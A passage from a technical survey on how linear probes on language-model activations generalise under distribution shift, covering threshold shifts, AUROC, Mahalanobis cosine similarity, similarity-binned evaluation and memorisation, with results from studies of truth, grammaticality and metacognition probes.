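After supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example dialogues, the same procedure gave +0.69 for OLMo 2 and +3.05 for Apertus, or AUROCs of about 0.69 and 0.98. The statements had not changed, so a separate embedding model would have given them the same similarity scores before and after fine-tuning. Yet the AUROC for Apertus was 0.16 in one checkpoint and 0.98 in another.

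### When only the threshold is wrong

Test activations can also all shift by the same vector. Every score of a linear probe then changes by the same amount, as in the earlier example of Spanish vocabulary, and only the threshold is wrong.

For the probe that uses only the general feature, true statements score 1 on average and false ones −1, with a standard deviation of 1. The threshold is 0, so accuracy is $\Phi(1) = 0.841$. If a new writing style raises every score by 1, the averages become 2 and 0. The probe still labels 97.7% of the true statements correctly, but only half of the false ones. Accuracy drops to 0.739, while AUROC stays at 0.921. Moving the threshold to 1 restores accuracy to 0.841.

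As Laubrock points out, a bias towards one answer cannot push sensitivity below chance, so an AUROC well below 0.5 needs a different explanation, such as a reversed feature.

A shift in scores leaves AUROC unchanged only if the whole test set shifts together. Suppose half of the statements are in the new style and half are in the old. AUROC is 0.921 within each half but 0.897 for the combined set, because some comparisons now pair a false statement whose score was raised with a true statement whose score was not. Pooling different kinds of input can make a threshold problem look like a decline in how well the probe ranks statements.

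Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, found large threshold shifts in practice. They trained probes to tell correct from incorrect answers to medical exam questions in textbook prose, then tested them on the same held-out facts in four styles. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the results were:

| Style | AUROC | Best cutoff | Accuracy at 0.5 | Accuracy at best cutoff |
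|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook | 0.808 | 0.64 | 0.740 | 0.765 |
| Patient | 0.730 | 0.97 | 0.645 | 0.675 |
| Clinical note | 0.681 | 1.00 | 0.595 | 0.650 |
| Colloquial | 0.699 | 0.04 | 0.630 | 0.680 |

The best cutoff varies across almost the whole scale, but using it recovers only 3 to 6 points of accuracy. Most of the gap to textbook prose remains, so the probe has also become worse at ranking correct answers above incorrect ones. The wide variation in the best cutoff probably exaggerates the threshold problem. Many of the raw probabilities are close to 0 or 1, so a large change in the cutoff affects few answers, and Mishra and colleagues chose each cutoff on the same 200 answers they then scored. The default threshold can still fail badly, though. For Gemma-3-4B on clinical notes, the reported accuracy and F1 score imply that the probe labelled only 15 of the 200 answers as correct,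 when 100 of them were.

A monitor with a fixed threshold is more vulnerable to a change of domain. In *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) scored texts for compliance with written rules by projecting activations onto a difference of class means. They concluded that the direction could transfer to new domains but the threshold could not. With one threshold fixed across domains, the false-positive rate at a 95% true-positive rate rose to between 77% and 94%. Their remedy is to reuse the direction and set a new threshold for each domain, which requires some labelled examples but no new probe.

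### Dissimilarity without harm, and harm without dissimilarity

Add a third feature to the model, with a value of about 20 for every training statement, true or false. It might encode the fact that they are all short English sentences. Because it doesn't separate the classes, the best probe gives it a weight of 0. Here are two possible changes in the test data, with the cosine between the average true test statement and the average true training statement:

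| Test data | Average true statement | Cosine | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | (1, 2, 20) | 1.00 | 0.999 |
| Third feature drops to 0 | (1, 2, 0) | 0.11 | 0.999 |
| Context feature reverses | (1, −2, 20) | 0.98 | 0.029 |

In the second row, the inputs shift at right angles to the probe direction, which greatly reduces cosine similarity but changes none of the scores. In the last row, the inputs look almost the same as the training data, but the probe fails almost completely. The true statements have even moved closer to the average false training statement, with a cosine similarity of 0.995.

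A probe fitted to a few hundred examples picks up small accidental weights in many directions, so a large enough shift in an irrelevant feature will move its scores. But if the shift is the same for every input, it moves every score by the same amount, which can make the threshold wrong but can't change how the probe ranks the inputs.

Other measures of distance have the same weakness. Mania and Sra (2020), in *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?*, discuss total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to any event:

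$$\mathrm{TV}(P, Q) = \sup_A |P(A) - Q(A)|.$$

Total variation covers every possible event, including many that no classifier responds to. To analyze image classifiers, Mania and Sra needed only the events in which particular combinations of models are right or wrong. Two distributions can be far apart in total variation even if the probabilities of those events hardly differ. In the second row of the table, total variation is close to its maximum of 1.

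The medical probes are a real example. Mishra and colleagues also tested them on 84 questions that patients had posted on Reddit. By every surface measure they used, these questions were less similar to the training questions than two other sets of exam questions were. Yet the probes for Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B reached AUROCs of 0.695 and 0.680 on them, while no model's probe scored above 0.60 on MedMCQA, one of the exam sets. The pattern was less clear for the two smaller models, whose probes scored 0.606 and 0.542 on the patients' questions.

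So accuracy should fall as similarity decreases only when the differences that the measure detects accompany changes in the features the probe uses. They often will, because context features depend on topic, template and wording, which embeddings also reflect, and each step away from the training data is likely to weaken some of those features. But this has to be tested for each probe and each kind of test data.

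### Comparing probe directions

Another approach compares the probe with a reference probe trained on the target data, instead of comparing inputs. The simplest measure is the ordinary cosine between the two weight vectors, but it can mislead because it counts every dimension equally, including those in which the target data hardly vary. For example, if the third feature is constant in the target data, probes with weights $(1, 0, 0)$ and $(1, 0, 3)$ rank all target inputs identically, but their cosine is only 0.32.

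Mahalanobis cosine similarity (MCS) corrects for this by weighting the comparison by the covariance of the target data. For a probe $w$ and a reference probe $w_{\text{ref}}$,

$$\mathrm{MCS}(w, w_{\text{ref}}) = \frac{w^\top \Sigma_{\text{tot}}\, w_{\text{ref}}}{\sqrt{w^\top \Sigma_{\text{tot}}\, w}\,\sqrt{w_{\text{ref}}^\top \Sigma_{\text{tot}}\, w_{\text{ref}}}},$$

where $\Sigma_{\text{tot}}$ is the covariance of all the target activations, with both classes together. The numerator is the covariance between the two probes' scores and the denominator is the product of their standard deviations, so MCS is the correlation between the two sets of scores on the target data. For the two probes just mentioned, it is 1. Despite the name, the weighting is the opposite of that in Mahalanobis distance, which uses the inverse covariance because it compares inputs.

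*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* introduced this comparison for truth probes and found that a straight-line fit to MCS accounted for 98% of the variation in AUROC on other kinds of truth and lying ($R^2 = 0.98$), compared with 56% for ordinary cosine. The activations had an effective dimensionality below 100 in a space of 8,192 dimensions, so most of an ordinary cosine came from directions that could hardly affect the probe's scores.

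Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, extended the test to 24 datasets: ten on truthfulness, six on classifying gender, and eight general benchmarks covering tasks such as sentiment and topic classification. For each pair of datasets within a domain, they trained a probe on one and split the other in half. They used one half to train the reference probe and compute the covariance, and the other to measure AUROC. Linear fits of AUROC gave these values:

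| Model, layer and domain | $R^2$ with MCS | $R^2$ with ordinary cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B, layer 33, truthfulness | 0.980 | 0.441 |
| Same, layers 20, 50 and 65 | 0.990, 0.963, 0.976 | about 0.4 to 0.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, layer 33, gender | 0.976 | 0.723 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, layer 33, general benchmarks | 0.936 | 0.057 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, truthfulness | 0.935 | 0.530 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, truthfulness | 0.994 | 0.656 |

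The result depends on correlations between dimensions. When Ying and colleagues kept only the variance of each dimension, the $R^2$ for the general benchmarks fell from 0.936 to 0.002.

### Why AUROC is nearly linear in MCS

Ying and colleagues also derived an exact formula for MCS. It assumes that half of the target examples belong to each class and that the reference probe is the best linear one, $w_{\text{ref}} = \Sigma^{-1}\delta$, where $\Sigma$ and $\delta$ now describe the target data. Let $z = \sqrt{\delta^\top\Sigma^{-1}\delta}$ be the signal-to-noise ratio of this reference probe, called the Fisher distance. No linear probe can have a higher one. The total covariance consists of the spread within the classes and the difference between them,

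$$\Sigma_{\text{tot}} = \Sigma + \tfrac{1}{4}\,\delta\delta^\top.$$

Putting this into the definition of MCS and simplifying gives

$$\mathrm{MCS} = \frac{s}{z}\sqrt{\frac{1 + z^2/4}{1 + s^2/4}},$$

where $s$ is the signal-to-noise ratio of the transferred probe on the target data. As $z$ grows, this approaches

$$\mathrm{MCS} = \frac{s}{\sqrt{4 + s^2}}.$$

Both MCS and AUROC are then S-shaped functions of $s$. Each rises steeply around $s = 0$ and flattens out for large values, and plotting one against the other cancels most of the curvature. At the centre, the slope of AUROC against MCS is $1/\sqrt{\pi} \approx 0.564$, whatever the task. The straight line with that slope stays close to the exact values until AUROC approaches 1:

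| $s$ | MCS for large $z$ | AUROC | Straight line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.447 | 0.760 | 0.752 |
| 2 | 0.707 | 0.921 | 0.899 |
| 3 | 0.832 | 0.983 | 0.969 |
| 4 | 0.894 | 0.998 | 1.005 |

Unlike the formula for MCS, the formula for AUROC requires normal distributions. Most scores were close enough to normal (73% of skewness values lay within ±0.5), and the relation stayed almost linear in simulations with clearly non-normal scores.

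For two classes of equal size, the limiting formula $s/\sqrt{4+s^2}$ equals the correlation between the probe's scores and the true labels. This is expected, because a reference probe that separates the classes perfectly gives scores that are practically the labels. When the Fisher distance is large, MCS and AUROC therefore both measure how well the same probe separates the same classes, here on different halves of the data. This explains why $R^2$ is so high, and it makes a high $R^2$ weak evidence about what causes a probe to transfer.

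### When the relation stops being linear

Ying and colleagues identify four conditions under which the straight line fails:

- **The wrong covariance.** If the weighting uses the covariance within the classes instead of the total covariance, MCS becomes $s/z$. It no longer flattens out along with AUROC, and on the main truthfulness data $R^2$ fell from 0.98 to 0.83.
- **A reference probe far from the optimal direction.** With the difference of class means as the reference, $R^2$ was 0.79 on the same data. Logistic regression came close enough to the optimum to work well.
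- **A small Fisher distance.** Each task then follows a line with its own slope, about 0.25 at the centre for $z = 1$ and 0.40 for $z = 2$. In simulated tasks with $z$ between 0.1 and 2, a single line for all of them had an $R^2$ of 0.666.
- **Unbalanced classes.** The factor $\tfrac{1}{4}$ in the formula becomes $\pi(1-\pi)$, where $\pi$ is the share of positive examples, and the slope grows steeper as the classes become less balanced. In simulations with $\pi$ between 0.5 and 0.004, $R^2$ was 0.84. This matters for monitors that look for rare events such as lies.

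The two-feature model has a small Fisher distance. When the context signal vanishes, the best probe for the test data uses only the general feature, so $z = 2$. The MCS between the trained probe and this best probe is 0.577. At that MCS, the universal line would predict an AUROC of 0.83, while the slope for $z = 2$ gives 0.73. The true value is 0.736.

In the language-model data, every Fisher distance was above 20, large enough that the slopes are practically the same. These distances are probably inflated, because Ying and colleagues computed them on training halves of about 2,000 examples or fewer, in spaces of at least 3,584 dimensions. With fewer examples than dimensions, a linear probe can nearly always separate the examples it was fitted to. By comparison, an AUROC of 0.95 on held-out data corresponds to a signal-to-noise ratio of only 2.3.

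MCS compares directions and doesn't measure how similar the inputs are. Two sets of texts on unrelated topics could give probes with an MCS near 1, and a set of statements and its negations could give one near −1. Computing MCS also requires labelled examples from the target data, both to train the reference probe and to find the best direction. With those labels, one can measure the probe's AUROC directly, so MCS doesn't help predict how well the probe will work on unlabelled data. Ying and colleagues suggest that unsupervised methods might supply the reference direction, but they leave this to future work.

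## What happens when test examples are grouped by similarity?

A test score averages over examples close to the probe's training data and examples far from it. A probe that labels 83% of a test set correctly might do about equally well at every distance, or it might make almost no mistakes near the training data and do much worse far away. Grouping the test examples by their similarity to the training data and scoring each group separately can show which is true.

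### The procedure

1. Score each test example's similarity to the probe's training set, using a measure fixed before looking at the probe's results.
2. Sort the examples by this score and cut the list into groups of equal size, the similarity bins.
3. For each bin, compute the probe's accuracy at its original threshold, its AUROC and the share of positive examples.
4. Give an interval for each accuracy and each AUROC.

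The probe and its threshold stay the same throughout. For an accuracy $p$ in a bin of $n$ examples, the standard error is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}},$$

and $p \pm 1.96\,\mathrm{SE}$ is an approximate 95% interval. AUROC has no formula this simple, so the usual choice is a bootstrap: draw $n$ examples from the bin with replacement, recompute the AUROC, repeat this a few thousand times and take the middle 95% of the results.

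The standard error formula assumes that the examples are independent, which they often aren't. If a probe always gets both statements about a city right or both wrong, 200 statements contain as much information as 100 independent ones, and the true standard error is $\sqrt{2}$ times what the formula gives. Resampling whole cities instead of single statements accounts for this dependence.

Bins can also have fixed boundaries, such as a cosine of 0.5 or 0.75. "Above 0.75" then means the same in every dataset, to the extent that cosines are comparable across datasets, but some bins may be almost empty. Bins with equal numbers of examples avoid that problem, but their boundaries differ between test sets.

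### An example with three bins

Here are invented results for a test set of 600 statements:

| Bin | Statements | Accuracy | Standard error | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most similar | 200 | 0.95 | 0.015 | 0.92 to 0.98 |
| Middle | 200 | 0.85 | 0.025 | 0.80 to 0.90 |
| Least similar | 200 | 0.70 | 0.032 | 0.64 to 0.76 |

Accuracy differs by 0.25 between the top and bottom bins, with a standard error of $\sqrt{0.015^2 + 0.032^2}$, or about 0.035, so chance is not a plausible explanation. One interpretation is that the probe gets worse with distance but still works reasonably well in the last bin.

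Suppose, though, that the first two bins are half positive and the last one is 80% positive. Someone who answered "positive" every time would score 0.80 there and beat the probe. An accuracy of 0.70 is also compatible with very different probes. Two of them appear below, together with balanced accuracy, the average of the shares labelled correctly in each class:

| Classifier in the last bin | Positives correct, of 160 | Negatives correct, of 40 | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
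|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe A | 112 | 28 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Probe B | 136 | 4 | 0.70 | 0.475 |
| Always "positive" | 160 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

Probe A still separates the classes. Probe B labels nearly everything positive and is slightly more likely to do so when the statement is negative. Under the binormal formula, the AUROC would be 0.77 for Probe A and 0.43 for Probe B. This is why the procedure includes AUROC and class balance as well as accuracy.

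One way to keep the class balance constant across bins is to sort the positive and negative examples separately by similarity, cut each list into thirds and combine the matching thirds. The two classes in a bin may then differ in similarity, so each class's average similarity is worth reporting. Bins can also differ in difficulty, so a reference probe is as useful here as for whole test sets.

### Bins or regression?

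Instead of forming bins, one can model the probability $p$ of a correct answer as a smooth function of the similarity score $s$, for example by logistic regression:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 s + \beta_2 y,$$

where $y$ is the example's label. Text length, topic or dataset can go in as further terms. Regression uses each example's exact score, whereas bins treat all examples in a bin alike and may separate two examples that are almost equally similar. It is also the easier way to check whether similarity still matters among examples with the same label and length.

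Fitting a straight line assumes that performance changes at a constant rate with similarity. If performance instead holds steady at first and then drops steeply, as in the two-feature model, the line would show a gentle decline throughout. Bins would show the drop if there were enough of them.

Whether the decline appears to speed up or slow down also depends on the scale. In the invented example, accuracy falls by 10 points and then by 15, so the decline seems to speed up. The log-odds for the three bins are 2.94, 1.73 and 0.85, so they fall by 1.21 and then by 0.89, and the decline slows down. Both scales are valid, but a claim that a probe "suddenly breaks" at some distance should hold on both. It is probably safest to plot the bins and report the regression next to them.

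### Seen and unseen words

Sorting test examples by their relation to the training data predates the current interest in truth probes. The simplest version uses two groups, words that occur in the probe's training data and words that don't. *Measuring Memorization Effect in Word-Level Neural Networks Probing* (2020) used these groups to check whether part-of-speech probes decode an abstract category like "noun" from the activations or just identify each word and output the tag it had in training.

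Test words that don't occur in the training set are mostly rare, so any difference between them and words that do occur there could be an effect of frequency. To control for this, the 2020 study split the training sentences at random into two halves and trained the probe on only one. Of the words that occur in just one half, those in the half used for training count as "seen" and those in the unused half count as "unseen". Because the split is random, the two groups have the same expected frequency.

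The study applied this to a network that translates from Czech to English. It compared static embeddings, which give a word the same vector in every sentence, with the network's contextual outputs. The gaps between accuracy on seen and unseen words, in percentage points, were:

| Probe and input | 50 training sentences | 30,000 training sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, static embeddings | 24.1 | 5.4 |
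| Non-linear, static embeddings | 21.8 | 4.1 |
| Linear, contextual outputs | 3.3 | 0.0 |
| Non-linear, contextual outputs | 4.4 | 1.6 |

The linear probe trained on static embeddings from 50 sentences scored 98.5% on seen words and 74.3% on unseen ones. The gap was much smaller for contextual outputs, and it shrank as the training set grew. This suggests that memorisation is a particular danger for probes trained on a few hundred examples.

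The method can't be used for common words, however. If a word occurs in $n$ training sentences, the chance that all of them fall in one given half is only about $(1/2)^n$, which is about one in a thousand for a word in ten sentences.

In *Dive into the Chasm*, Waldis, Hou and Gurevych (2024) later found a similar weakness in pretrained language models. They probed models such as BERT and RoBERTa on texts arguing for or against eight controversial topics, and compared words and phrases that had occurred in the probe's training data with those that had not. They measured F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of positive predictions that are right) and recall (the share of positives found), averaged over the classes. For parts of speech, F1 was on average 15.8 points lower on unseen words than on the whole test set. The gap was 6.0 points for names of people, places and organisations,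 and 1.9 points for grammatical relations between words.

These figures come from a random split, where unseen words are few and mostly rare, so they mix the effect of a word being new with the effect of it being rare. The 2020 method removes this mixture. When Waldis and colleagues held out whole topics, the share of unseen words in the part-of-speech test rose from 14% to 19%, but the deficit on them shrank to 14.0 points. Ordinary vocabulary from the held-out topics now counted as unseen, and it was easier to tag than the rare words. The words grouped as "unseen" can therefore be quite different in two test sets.

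### Test sets stratified by overlap

Elangovan, He and Verspoor (2021) used four groups instead of two in *Memorization vs. Generalization*. They studied fine-tuned BERT models, not probes on frozen ones, but the method is the same. For each test item, they found the most similar training item by the cosine between their word counts, leaving out common words such as "the". They then divided the test set twice, first at fixed cosines of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, and then into four equal groups.

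On BC2GM, a task of finding gene names in biomedical sentences, the two divisions gave different pictures:

| Group | F1, fixed boundaries | Share of test set | F1, equal quarters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least similar | 74.5 | 19.8% | 75.4 |
| Second | 82.4 | 74.1% | 79.8 |
| Third | 87.1 | 5.1% | 82.1 |
| Most similar | 78.5 | 0.9% | 85.9 |

When the test sentences are split by similarity into four equal-sized groups, F1 rises steadily with similarity to the training data. When the groups have fixed similarity boundaries instead, performance seems to collapse for the sentences most like the training data, but that group has only 47 sentences, and the drop in recall comes from six of them.

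Elangovan and colleagues' results on BC3ACT, where the model decides whether a text describes an interaction between proteins, are a real example of the class-balance problem. Accuracy fell from 88.8% on the quarter of test examples least similar to the training data to 77.3% on the most similar quarter, while F1 rose slightly, from 57.6 to 59.8. They suspected that class balance was the cause, because half of the training examples were positive but only about one in six test examples were, and the positive test examples were somewhat more similar to the training data.

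The reported precision, recall and accuracy imply that positives made up about 9% of the least similar quarter and 20% of the most similar. Always answering "negative" would have given accuracies of about 91% and 80%, better than the model in both quarters. The share of negatives that the model wrongly labelled positive rose from about 10% to 25%, which accounts for the fall in accuracy, while recall rose only from 81% to 85%. The higher F1 is entirely due to the larger share of positives. With 9% positives, the same error rates would have given an F1 of about 40 in the most similar quarter. So on this task the model did somewhat worse on familiar-looking texts, even though its F1 was higher.

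In a set of film reviews, word overlap again did not capture negation, giving "good movie" and "it's still not a good movie" a similarity of 1. Accuracy hardly varied when these reviews were divided by similarity into four equal groups (92.8%, 93.2%, 94.1% and 92.9%).

### Is memorisation a fault?

These methods treat a higher score on seen items as a warning sign. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) objected to this attitude in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, where they criticised a proposal to prefer probes that do well on a real task but badly on a control task, in which each word gets a random label. A probe can solve the control task only by memorising, so the proposal selects probes that memorise poorly. Pimentel and colleagues question why a probe should be penalised for memorising, since knowing a language consists partly of memorised facts, most obviously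 its vocabulary.

They also point out that the control task is easy. A lookup table with no trained parameters can return each word's training label and assign the most common label to new words. If 5% of the test words are new and 80% of those get the wrong label, the table's accuracy is $1 - 0.05 \times 0.80 = 0.96$.

The answer depends on whether the language model or only the probe has memorised the label. If the language model has memorised that a certain word is a noun, or that Baghdad is in Iraq, this can show up in its activations even for words and cities that were not in the probe's training data. If only the probe has memorised the label, its score on that item reflects its training set, and the activations need only identify the word. The 2020 study on word-level probing treats memorising very frequent words as sensible for a network, but aims to measure the effect so that nobody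 mistakes it for abstraction. Comparing the probe's scores on seen and unseen items measures this effect without penalising the model for what it has memorised.

Pimentel and colleagues argue that, in terms of information, there is no difference between a probe learning a task and a representation encoding it. Activations that are unique to each sentence contain all the information in the sentence, including its grammar, and a good enough probe could extract it. They concede that some representations make information easier to extract, though they know of no rigorous definition of that ease. A gap in performance between seen and unseen items is best understood as evidence about how easily a given probe can extract the information with a given amount of training data, and it can't show that the information is absent.

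Elangovan and colleagues note that a system trained on enough varied data can rely on memorisation in the real world, so memorisation may not matter in practice. But a lie detector can't be trained on such data if nobody can collect examples of the lies it will have to catch.

### Grammaticality across forty datasets

In the most thorough study of similarity and probe accuracy, Li and Kim tested whether 25 language models, from 14 million to 14 billion parameters, represent the difference between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. Their data came mainly from BLiMP, a collection of English datasets in which each grammatical sentence is paired with a closely matched ungrammatical one. Each dataset covers one kind of contrast, and related datasets are grouped by phenomenon, such as subject-verb agreement.

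The researchers used 40 datasets that mark the critical word, where the error becomes certain. In "These dogs likes to jump", the critical word is "likes". For each model, they trained a difference-of-means probe on each dataset and tested it on all 40, giving 1,600 combinations. They did this separately for activations at the critical word, at the token before it and at the final punctuation mark. Each probe used 1,600 sentences, and they averaged the results over 100 random samples.

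A probe counted as successful if it beat probes trained on shuffled labels by a statistically significant margin of at least 5 percentage points. The token before the critical word served as a control, because nothing there distinguishes a grammatical sentence from an ungrammatical one. Probes at that token scored between 2.62 points below and 1.65 points above the shuffled-label probes, so Li and Kim set the threshold at 5 points.

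At the final token, the share of successful combinations ranged from 7.8% for the smallest Pythia model to 94.4% for Llama-3.1-8B. Most successful combinations involved two different phenomena. Excluding combinations within a single phenomenon lowered the success rate by an average of only 2.20% at the final token and 4.06% at the critical word.

Probes tested on the phenomenon they were trained on were more accurate than probes tested on a different one. Averaged over the models, the advantage was 14.0 points at the critical word (range 6.14 to 18.26) and 6.64 points at the final token (range 2.13 to 11.03). The advantage may be larger at the critical word because the activation there reflects the particular kind of error, while the final activation has to summarise the whole sentence. Critical-word probes were more accurate than final-token probes when they succeeded, but they succeeded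 on fewer combinations.

Sentences about the same phenomenon tend to look alike, however, so the advantage might be one of surface similarity. Li and Kim therefore measured the similarity of each pair of datasets in three ways, using only the grammatical sentences:

- The Kullback–Leibler divergence between their distributions of sentence length.
- The percentage of distinct words they share.
- The average cosine between their sentences' activations in the tested model.

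All three helped to predict accuracy in a linear mixed-effects model,

$$\text{accuracy}_{ijm} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 L_{ij} + \beta_2 W_{ij} + \beta_3 R_{ijm} + u_m + \varepsilon_{ijm},$$

where $i$ and $j$ are the training and test datasets, $m$ is the language model, and $L$, $W$ and $R$ are the three measures. The term $u_m$ lets each language model have its own average level, so that a strong model's high accuracies don't pass for an effect of similarity. The effects were significant but small. When Li and Kim subtracted them, the remaining accuracies were still far above those of the shuffled-label probes, and the pattern of successes barely changed. Probes were also still more accurate within a phenomenon than across phenomena. So surface similarity, as these measures capture it, explains neither the transfer between phenomena nor all of the advantage within them.

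The regression's significance tests are probably too optimistic, because each dataset takes part in 79 of the 1,600 combinations, which makes the results far from independent, and the model has no term for individual datasets. The accuracy left after subtraction also depends on where each measure has its zero. The cosine between activations correlated with accuracy even at the token before the critical word, where there is no grammatical difference to find, so a correlation between similarity and accuracy can evidently arise without the property the probe is meant to decode.

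Probes might also take a shortcut by detecting probability instead of grammaticality, since grammatical sentences are usually more probable. To test this, Li and Kim trained probes on the least probable grammatical sentences and the most probable ungrammatical ones, which reverses the usual relation. If the probes had relied on probability, they should have failed on ordinary test sentences, but the largest drop in any model was 3.19 points.

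In the five models with the strongest results, probes trained on English also worked to some extent on other languages. In the two Llama models, they succeeded only slightly less often than probes trained on the test language itself, but in OLMo-7B and Qwen3-4B they succeeded much less often.

### Grammatical or merely acceptable?

A sentence can also sound bad because it is absurd, false or hard to picture. Linguists call the overall impression of how good a sentence sounds its acceptability, and grammaticality is only one factor in it. Li and Kim ran three tests to find out whether their probes detect grammaticality or acceptability.

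The first test measured transfer between grammar datasets and 26 datasets about other properties, such as the plausibility of events, the truth of statements and how easily a sentence evokes an image. Grammar probes succeeded on these other datasets in 11.2% of cases, and probes trained on the other datasets succeeded on grammar in 11.5%. Probes trained on one grammar dataset succeeded on another in 55.9% of cases. Grammar and the other properties therefore overlap somewhat, but most of the overlap involves a few datasets.

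The next test used implausible sentences, in which the verb and its arguments don't fit together in meaning, whether or not the grammar is correct. A probe for acceptability should classify nearly all of them as "bad". Yet probes trained on plausible sentences lost only 1.06 points of accuracy on average when tested on implausible ones. Of the probes that had succeeded on a plausible dataset, 90.2% also succeeded on its implausible counterpart.

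Finally, they removed the shared part directly. If $\theta$ is the grammar probe's direction and $\phi$ is the direction for another property, the adjusted probe is

$$\theta_\phi = \theta - \frac{\theta^\top \phi}{\lVert \phi \rVert^2}\,\phi,$$

which is at right angles to $\phi$. They took $\phi$ to be either the average direction of the 26 datasets or the single direction most similar to $\theta$. In both versions, the adjusted probes worked almost as well as the original ones. As a control, they removed the average of 26 grammar directions from other datasets, and the probes could no longer distinguish grammatical sentences.

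The control shows that the procedure can destroy a signal when it removes the right direction. It also supports a general representation, since the directions from other grammar datasets evidently contained the information the probe was using. But each adjustment removes only one direction, and acceptability could involve several. Li and Kim conclude that their probes detect a mixture in which grammaticality dominates. Successful English probes in the five strongest models also had a modest average accuracy of 66.6%, so a 6.64-point advantage within a phenomenon is a large part of their margin over chance.

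### Splits that control similarity

Researchers can also limit similarity when they divide the data. In grouped cross-validation, they assign whole groups of related examples, such as all sentences from one document, to either training or test. Elangovan and colleagues did this with AIMed, a dataset of protein interactions that others had usually split at random. Keeping documents together lowered test examples' average word-count similarity to the nearest training example from 0.97 to 0.67. The F1 score of BioBERT, a BERT model for biomedical text, fell from 77.9 to 64.4, and the scores of two older types of network fell about as much.

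Grouping examples by problem barely changed a linear probe's performance in *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk, 2026). Goel and colleagues gave language models multi-step arithmetic problems, some with the answer to an earlier step replaced by a wrong one. The probe had to detect from the activations whether the context contained an error. A random split can put versions of the same problem in both the training and test sets. Holding out whole problems instead changed AUROC by at most 0.003 in any of five model configurations. For Llama-3.1-8B, AUROC was 0.997 with the random split and 0.998 with the grouped one.

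This is less surprising given that every problem has a correct version and at least one corrupted version, so matching a test problem to one from training would not be enough to predict its label. In AIMed, by contrast, near-identical sentences often appear on both sides of a random split. Grouping also left some similarity between training and test problems. Goel and colleagues generated their 500 problems from only 12 template functions, so a held-out problem usually differs from some training problem mainly in its numbers.

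In a second, stricter control, Goel and colleagues trained the probe on four of five types of error and tested it on the fifth. The types included answers that were too large by one, ten times too large, or in the wrong unit. AUROC stayed above 0.91 for every model and every held-out type, so the probe probably hadn't learned only what particular errors look like. They acknowledge that wrong answers can still differ from right ones in digits, size or length, and the five types may share some of these cues.

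In a long sequence of tokens, neighbouring positions can be near-duplicates even if no text repeats. Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) dealt with this case in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*. They prompted six language models with 20,000 letters generated by a hidden Markov model, a random process that moves between hidden states and emits a symbol at each step. An ideal observer of the letters would track a belief state, which is the probability of each hidden state given the letters so far. Balcells and colleagues trained linear probes to predict these probabilities from activations at the last 5,000 positions, and scored the probes by $R^2$, the share of variance explained.

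In their main analysis, they trained the probe on 1,000 random positions and tested it on the other 4,000. Because these processes change slowly, nearly every test position had a nearby training position with a similar belief state. They therefore repeated the analysis with a contiguous split, training on the first 1,000 positions and testing on the rest, and with held-out sequences, testing on a different sequence from the same process. Across all 240 combinations of language model and process, the median $R^2$ at the best layer was 0.986 for the random split, 0.970 for the contiguous split and 0.976 for held-out sequences.

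One family of processes, called Arch, was an exception that the medians over all the processes would have hidden. For Qwen3.5-9B and the slowest-changing version of Arch, $R^2$ was 0.88 with the random split, 0.64 with the contiguous split and 0.74 on a new sequence. For a faster-changing version, the values were 0.94, 0.92 and 0.92. Balcells and colleagues suggest, but haven't tested, that 1,000 positions of a slow process cover only some of the possible belief states, so the probe has to extrapolate to the others. If they are right, a longer training sequence should fix the problem.

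Waldis and colleagues controlled similarity another way, by holding out topics. Averaged over eight models, this lowered F1 by 11.0 points for classifying an argument's stance, by 4.5 for names and by only 0.5 for parts of speech. Their part-of-speech probes were nearly 16 points worse on unseen words, but holding out topics raised the share of unseen words by only 5 percentage points, which would lower the overall score by about 0.8 points (5% of 16). A probe can therefore do much worse on unfamiliar inputs with little effect on its overall score if the test set contains few of them.

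### Scoring individual questions

Nearly all of this evidence compares whole datasets or splits examples by a simple criterion, such as whether a word is new. No published study of probes on frozen language models appears to group test examples by their embedding similarity to the training set and report accuracy for each group. *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer, 2026) comes closest, but it uses continuous distances instead of groups.

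In one study, researchers trained ten language models to predict the probability each would assign to the correct option of a multiple-choice question before answering it. A linear probe on the last layer made the prediction. The researchers also trained small weight matrices added inside the model (LoRA), so its activations adapted to the task. The questions covered general science, medicine and arithmetic, and the test questions came from categories absent from training. To measure each test question's distance from the training data, they embedded every question with Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B and averaged the cosine distances to the 100 nearest training questions.

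The trained predictions correlated with actual accuracy at 0.73 on average. Yax and colleagues then asked whether they really followed accuracy or a related quantity, output consistency, which is high when the model concentrates its probability on one option, right or wrong:

$$\text{consistency} = 1 - \frac{H}{\log M},$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the model's distribution over the $M$ options. Suppose a model gives 97% to a wrong option and 1% to each of three others, including the correct one. Its accuracy on the question is 0.01 and its consistency is 0.88. A prediction of 0.8 would then be close to the consistency and badly wrong about the accuracy.

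For each of 38,581 test questions and each of five training sets, the prediction's error relative to consistency was subtracted from its error relative to accuracy. This difference rose with distance from the training data, with a correlation of 0.49. The predictions were closer to accuracy for questions near the training data and closer to consistency for questions further away.

With a correlation of 0.49, a linear fit on distance explains about 24% of the variance. Some of that could reflect differences between subjects, because only the arithmetic test questions were very close to their training set. But when models trained on science or medicine predicted their accuracy on the same arithmetic questions, their predictions followed consistency, so subject alone can't explain the result. All the distances come from one embedding model, and nobody has repeated the analysis with fully frozen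 activations.

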